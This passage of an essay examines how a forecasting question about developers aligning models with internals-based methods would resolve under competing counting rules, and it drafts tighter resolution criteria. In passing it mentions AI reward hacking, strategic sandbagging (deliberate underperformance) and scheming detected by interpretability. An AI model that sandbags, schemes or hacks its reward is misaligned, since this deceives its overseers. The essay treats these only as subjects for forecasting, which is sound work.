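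Methods can also reinforce each other instead of overlapping. In RLFR, training contributes 10 points to the fall in hallucination if it is counted first, and 26 if it is counted after the probes and repairs. Prasad and colleagues divide the total 58% fall into 10 points from the trained model itself, 35 from the repairs' effect on the rest of the answer, and 13 from the repairs' own corrections. They credit training only with what it achieves alone, although it also made the repairs work better.

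FSRL is the extreme case because the model changes only when its adapter is trained on preference data. Whichever of the two is added last therefore gets credit for the entire change.

"Without the method" also needs a definition, because a developer that gave up one method would probably use another. Goodfire's probe looks effective compared with no filtering, but it did no better than dropping the data from the four worst source models. In *Steering RL Training*, closing the loophole also kept hacking at about 0%. The main-cause rule should specify the comparison, the behaviour, the scale and the treatment of overlap. That is a lot to write into a question, but leaving any of them out would make a dispute more likely.

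### A separate category for hybrids

A forecaster could add a third category, "hybrid", for methods that use preferences and internals together. This would describe R2M and FPO more accurately than either of the other two categories. It would also let people agree on what a developer did without first agreeing on which part was more important.

A hybrid category still requires counting rules, because it needs one boundary with ordinary preference training and another with internals-based alignment. If the any-use rule sets the lower boundary and the replacement rule sets the upper one, a single training repair prompted by an SAE makes a model hybrid, and a single round of DPO keeps it from counting as internals-based. Nearly every leading developer could then fall into the category, so a forecaster could confidently predict "hybrid" while knowing almost nothing about how important internals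 would become.

Using the update rule for the lower boundary would make the hybrid category smaller, because developers that only filter data or repair environments would remain in the preference group, despite the objections to counting them there. Using the main-cause rule for the upper boundary would let some models leave the hybrid category before preference training disappeared, but only if someone published the necessary comparisons.

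The name "hybrid" is also ambiguous. A deception penalty added to verifiable rewards is a hybrid in the broad sense, but someone who takes "hybrid" to mean preferences plus internals would exclude it. A model trained with neither preferences nor internals would need its own category.

Splitting the hybrids by where internals were used would preserve more information. One group could contain models where internals affected only the data or people's decisions, and another could contain models where internals entered the reward, the loss or the forward pass. This split would show a move from filtering data to training on probe scores, which a single hybrid category would hide. The question could record separately whether preference optimisation was still in use.

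## How one forecasting question resolves under each rule

Here is an invented example of a forecasting question: "By 31 December 2028, will a leading developer state in an official document that it aligned a released model with a method based on the model's internals?" The question sets a deadline and names a type of evidence, but it doesn't specify which counting rule applies, and the answer depends on the rule.

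Neither Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probability forecasts, nor Manifold, where people bet play money, appears to have a question like this. Two of the closest are in a 2026 collection that opens with *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). One is whether a lab will publish an interpretability method that reliably detects scheming, and the other is whether a lab will require inspection of a model's internal mechanisms before releasing a superintelligent system. Both are about checking a model rather than training it. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* is about training, but specifically whether a leading model will reason in something other than human language. Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* covers revenue from interpretability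 in 2028, and its creator will resolve it by personal estimate.

### Three readings and one blended forecast

Suppose a forecaster isn't sure how the resolver will read the question. All the numbers below are invented.

| Reading | Chance of yes | Credence that the resolver will use it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement rule | 3% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Update rule | 30% | 50% | 15.0% |
| Any-use rule | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
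| Blended forecast | | | 44.1% |

The main-cause rule gets no credence here, because developers rarely publish the comparison it needs.

The 30% for the update rule is the product of a 50% chance that a leading developer uses such a method and a 60% chance that, if so, it discloses the use. The 50% could reasonably be higher, since putting a probe's score into a reward is not especially hard. It could also be lower, since two Goodfire researchers acknowledged in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that their intentional design techniques were immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models at the time. A forecaster who put use at 90% and disclosure at one third would also get 30%, despite expecting a very different future for alignment.

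A forecaster who wants a good score and can't find out which rule applies should enter 44.1%. But this blend doesn't match the probability under any of the three readings, so other people can learn little from it about what developers will do. It would also rise to 57.1%, without any news about AI, if the forecaster moved 20 points of credence from the update rule to the any-use rule.

A common way to score a forecast is by its squared error, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Suppose one forecaster assumes the update rule and enters 30%, another assumes the any-use rule and enters 95%, and the question resolves yes:

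$$(1-0.30)^2 = 0.49, \qquad (1-0.95)^2 = 0.0025$$

If the question resolves yes, the first forecaster's error is 196 times the second's, even though the two may agree about what developers will do. If it resolves no, the errors are 0.09 and 0.9025, and the second forecaster scores much worse.

Ambiguity also increases the expected error of a forecaster who blends the readings correctly. With the figures in the table, the blended forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.247, compared with about 0.125 if the forecaster knew in advance which rule applied. About half of the expected error therefore comes from uncertainty about the rule.

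### What the 2026 documents already answer

Under the any-use rule, the answer may already be yes because of Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, unless "released" requires general availability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released widely, also comes close to qualifying. When an early version answered an English prompt in Russian, readable translations of its activations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But a strict resolver would want a statement that Anthropic repaired the faulty data before release, not just that researchers found it.

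A question can also fail because the event it asks about has already happened. Metaculus once asked whether, before 2026, Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. The question's author didn't know that Facebook had already done so, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. The any-use version of the sample question could also be resolved as ambiguous unless it requires a model released after the question opens.

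Under the update rule, Alibaba comes closest to meeting the criteria, but the *Qwen-Scope* experiments don't show how it trained any released model. The question would be settled if Alibaba stated in a model card or technical report that it had used the SAE loss term to train a particular released model, such as a Qwen4 model. Published training code would also be enough if Alibaba confirmed that the code had produced the released weights. A low rate of language switching in a released model wouldn't show that Alibaba had used the loss term, since better data could have the same effect.

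Even if Alibaba made a clear statement, people could still dispute whether keeping Chinese words out of English answers counts as alignment and whether Alibaba is a "leading developer". The 2026 collection of questions lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and xAI. If each of these five had an independent 7% chance of producing a yes, the chance of at least one yes would be about 30%. Adding Alibaba with a 30% chance would raise the total to 51%.

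### Earlier questions decided by their wording

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), this was just enough for a gold medal. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved yes for the maths contest. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no, because it required a model that some people outside the developer could already run. A third market, listed on Struct, was supposed to resolve yes if "any AI" won gold, but its rules named two prize organisations as its sources. Its yes shares were worth a tenth of a cent each after about $1 million of trading.

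Forecasters noticed such differences before the outcome was known. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, one trader pointed out that real-money markets were at 30% and Manifold was at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source model. If so, much of the gap reflected the wording rather than a disagreement about AI. Someone also objected that outsiders couldn't verify a win and would be "taking the AI developer's word for it". The sample question has the same weakness, because only the developer knows how it trained its model.

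Questions about AI-made songs raise nearly the same counting problem as hybrid alignment methods. Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20*, which concerns the main US singles chart and runs until the end of 2026, stood at 26% with 911 forecasters in August 2026. One reader of a forecasting contest that included this question asked what "AI-created" covered. It could mean a human composition with an AI voice, AI lyrics that people had edited and sung, or a human song with a couple of AI-generated loops. The reader's estimates ranged from 5% to 80% depending on the criteria. Another reader replied that the criteria were on the question's page, so reading them carefully would remove some of this uncertainty.

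Other question writers have drawn the line in different places:

- Manifold's *Will a fully AI-generated song reach Billboard Top 10 by 2027?* allows no human singing, songwriting or production, much as the replacement rule allows no preference optimisation.
- Manifold's *AI-generated song in Billboard Top 100 by end of 2025?* requires AI to have generated or significantly assisted at least half of the audio content. This resembles the main-cause rule, though it measures how much AI contributed to the song, not how much difference it made.
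- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed over 10 million* (2023) times on Spotify considers only the primary vocals. This is like naming the entry points that count.

The first of these questions also has conflicting deadlines. Its criteria require the song to chart by the end of 2026, but its answer options run to the end of 2027, and traders put 68% on the 2027 options.

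A Metaculus question about AI that builds other AI asks when a system will be able to build a programming system that can itself write speech-recognition software "from scratch". Some commenters argued that this was already possible, since a coding model can write a short script that trains a standard network on public data. Others apparently took "from scratch" to require a new network design. The question's background section supports the stricter reading, because it discusses AI that improves itself. But Metaculus resolves questions by their criteria and uses the background only in rare cases, so an author can't rely on it to supply a missing definition.

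### Ambiguity, annulment and silence

Metaculus has two outcomes for questions that it can't resolve normally, and it scores neither. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict or leave out the relevant information. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the criteria don't determine how to resolve it, or when an assumption behind the question has failed. If the sample question had no rule for missing information, a developer's failure to describe its training could make the question ambiguous, whereas a dispute over the counting rule would be a reason to annul it.

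Metaculus also warns about questions that can realistically resolve only one way. A heavy burden of proof favours "no", which is acceptable if the criteria provide a clear route to each answer. The any-use rule favours "yes", because nobody can show that internals never influenced a decision. Unless a clause makes "no" the default at the deadline, the question can realistically only resolve "yes" or be annulled.

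Such failures are fairly common. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8% and estimated a rate of about 4% for questions written by their own AI system. An expert checked 100 of those questions and found three that should have been annulled, all because data were unavailable. In two of them, the sources named in the criteria didn't publish the information. A question that relies on system cards to describe training signals could fail in the same way.

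Annulling a question can waste a lot of effort. In 2025, Metaculus asked whether US residents would be able to order Starbucks delivery through a major AI interface. The question attracted about 1,300 forecasters, and the forecast stood at 75% when Metaculus annulled it 20 days after it opened.

A contributor to Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends resolving unclear outcomes to a probability, such as 75% yes, instead of N/A. This works for an event that partly happened but less well for a dispute about what the question means. Suppose only the any-use version of the sample question came true, and the resolver chose 30% because that reading was judged 30% likely to be the right one. A forecaster who had entered 30% under the update rule would get a perfect score by coincidence.

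The 2028 deadline makes this harder. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that longer questions leave more time for the world to change in ways the wording doesn't cover. For example, a source may disappear, so the criteria need a fallback. Questions about AI may be especially prone to disputes. Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, estimated that fewer than 5% of markets on the betting site Polymarket were contentious, but thought AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus were much worse.

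### A better version of the question

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event had happened. The sample question fails because even a clairvoyant who could read every line of a developer's training code would have to ask which rule to apply.

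*Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, by the forecasting software company FutureSearch, gives a simpler example, "Will Waymo expand to London?" A press release, a testing permit and a first paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they might come months apart. FutureSearch advises question writers to choose one event and name the document that would prove it.

The draft question below uses the update rule. Its title is "Will a major AI developer report using model internals in the training signal of a released model by the end of 2028?" The word "report" makes clear that the question depends on what developers disclose.

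1. The question resolves yes if, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, a listed developer reports in an accepted document that it used a qualifying method to train a model it released in that period. Otherwise it resolves no.
2. The listed developers are Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, including any successor company.
3. A released model is one that the developer offers as a product and that the general public can use or download. Research checkpoints and models available only to selected partners don't count.
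4. A method qualifies if a quantity read from the activations of the model under training, or of an earlier copy of it, enters the reward or the loss. It also qualifies if the developer adds a vector to the activations, or removes a direction from them, while the training algorithm computes the gradient. Training a specialist model counts if the developer then distils it into the released model.
5. The developer must have chosen the method deliberately to improve honesty, hallucination, sycophancy, reward hacking, harmful compliance or needless refusal.
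6. Data selection doesn't count, including the discarding of whole responses during a run. Human decisions, monitoring, accidents and scorers that predict only overall preference don't count either.
7. Accepted documents are system cards, model cards, technical reports, and papers or posts that the developer publishes. A public statement by a named employee, or by an outside assessor with access to the training, also counts unless the developer denies it within 30 days. Every document must identify the model and say how the internals entered training.
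8. Silence counts as no, as does a general statement that interpretability "informed" training. Documents published after the deadline don't change the answer.

Some of these choices could reasonably go the other way. The sandbagging question in the 2026 collection accepts credible private confirmation from a lab or an auditor, which would catch more true cases. The draft doesn't count private confirmation because most forecasters could never check it. Its definition of a released model follows the Manifold question about neuralese, whose creator changed the title to make clear that it meant a model used by millions of people, not a research project.

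The accepted documents also have to be practical to search. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and the system card for Claude Mythos Preview alone has 244 pages. The resolver can easily check a yes if someone points to the right passage, but to resolve the question as no, they would have to rely on forecasters to find any contrary evidence before the deadline.

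### Verdicts on borderline cases

The examples in the table show how the author intends the criteria to apply. Except where noted, an accepted document confirms the facts in each case, and a listed developer released the model after the question opened.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on a frozen copy supply a reward against hallucination | Yes | A reading enters the reward |
| The developer adds a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards | Yes | The vector alters the forward pass |
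| A system automatically gives zero reward to responses that a probe flags | Yes | The reading changes the reward |
| The system discards those responses instead | No | Data selection |
| People repair a training environment after reading SAE features | No | Human decision |
| An SAE loss term stops a released Qwen model from switching languages | No | Language switching isn't a listed behaviour |
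| Alibaba tests an SAE loss term on a research checkpoint | No | Not a released model |
| Goodfire trains Google's Gemma on probe rewards and publishes the weights | No | Goodfire isn't a listed developer |
| An inoculation prompt replaces the sycophancy vector | No | Uses no activations |
| Probes monitor a product but play no part in training | No | No effect on the weights |
| A software error adds probe scores to the reward | No | Not deliberate |

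The monitoring case already exists outside the leading developers. Goodfire lists an October 2025 project with Rakuten that used SAE probes in production to detect personal information. A headline about interpretability "in production" could easily mislead a resolver who didn't check whether the probes had affected training.

### Several narrow questions in place of one

The draft covers only the update rule, so a no would leave out data filtering and repairs made by people. Metaculus recommends replacing a broad question with several specific ones. In place of "Will the US decline as a world power?", for example, it suggests asking about GDP rankings, reserve currencies and public debt. The same approach would work here, using the developers, models, documents and dates in the draft:

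- Will a developer report that people changed a released model's training because of something they saw in its internals?
- Will a developer report using a released model's internals to filter or relabel its training data?
- Will a developer report using internals in the reward, the loss or the forward pass? This is the drafted question.
- Will a developer report that it trained a released model without any preference optimisation and used an internals-based method in its place?
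- Will a developer publish a comparison in which an internals-based method accounts for more than half of the reduction in a listed behaviour, even when the method comes last in the order?
- Will at least three of the six developers state explicitly whether they used internals in the training signal of their newest released model?

The first three questions separate the entry points that the any-use rule combines. The next two test the replacement and main-cause rules. The last measures disclosure, which helps to interpret a no on the drafted question. A no would be good evidence that the six developers weren't doing such training if they all explicitly denied it, but would mean very little if none of them said anything.

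Metaculus can put related questions on one page and score each separately. It also offers conditional pairs, which ask for the chance of one event if another does or doesn't happen. An author could use one to ask whether Google will report training on internals, on the condition that it explicitly says whether it does. Metaculus would annul that forecast if Google stayed silent, so forecasters wouldn't have to guess how likely Google was to disclose its methods. The answer could still understate how often developers train on internals, because those that do may be the least willing to say so.
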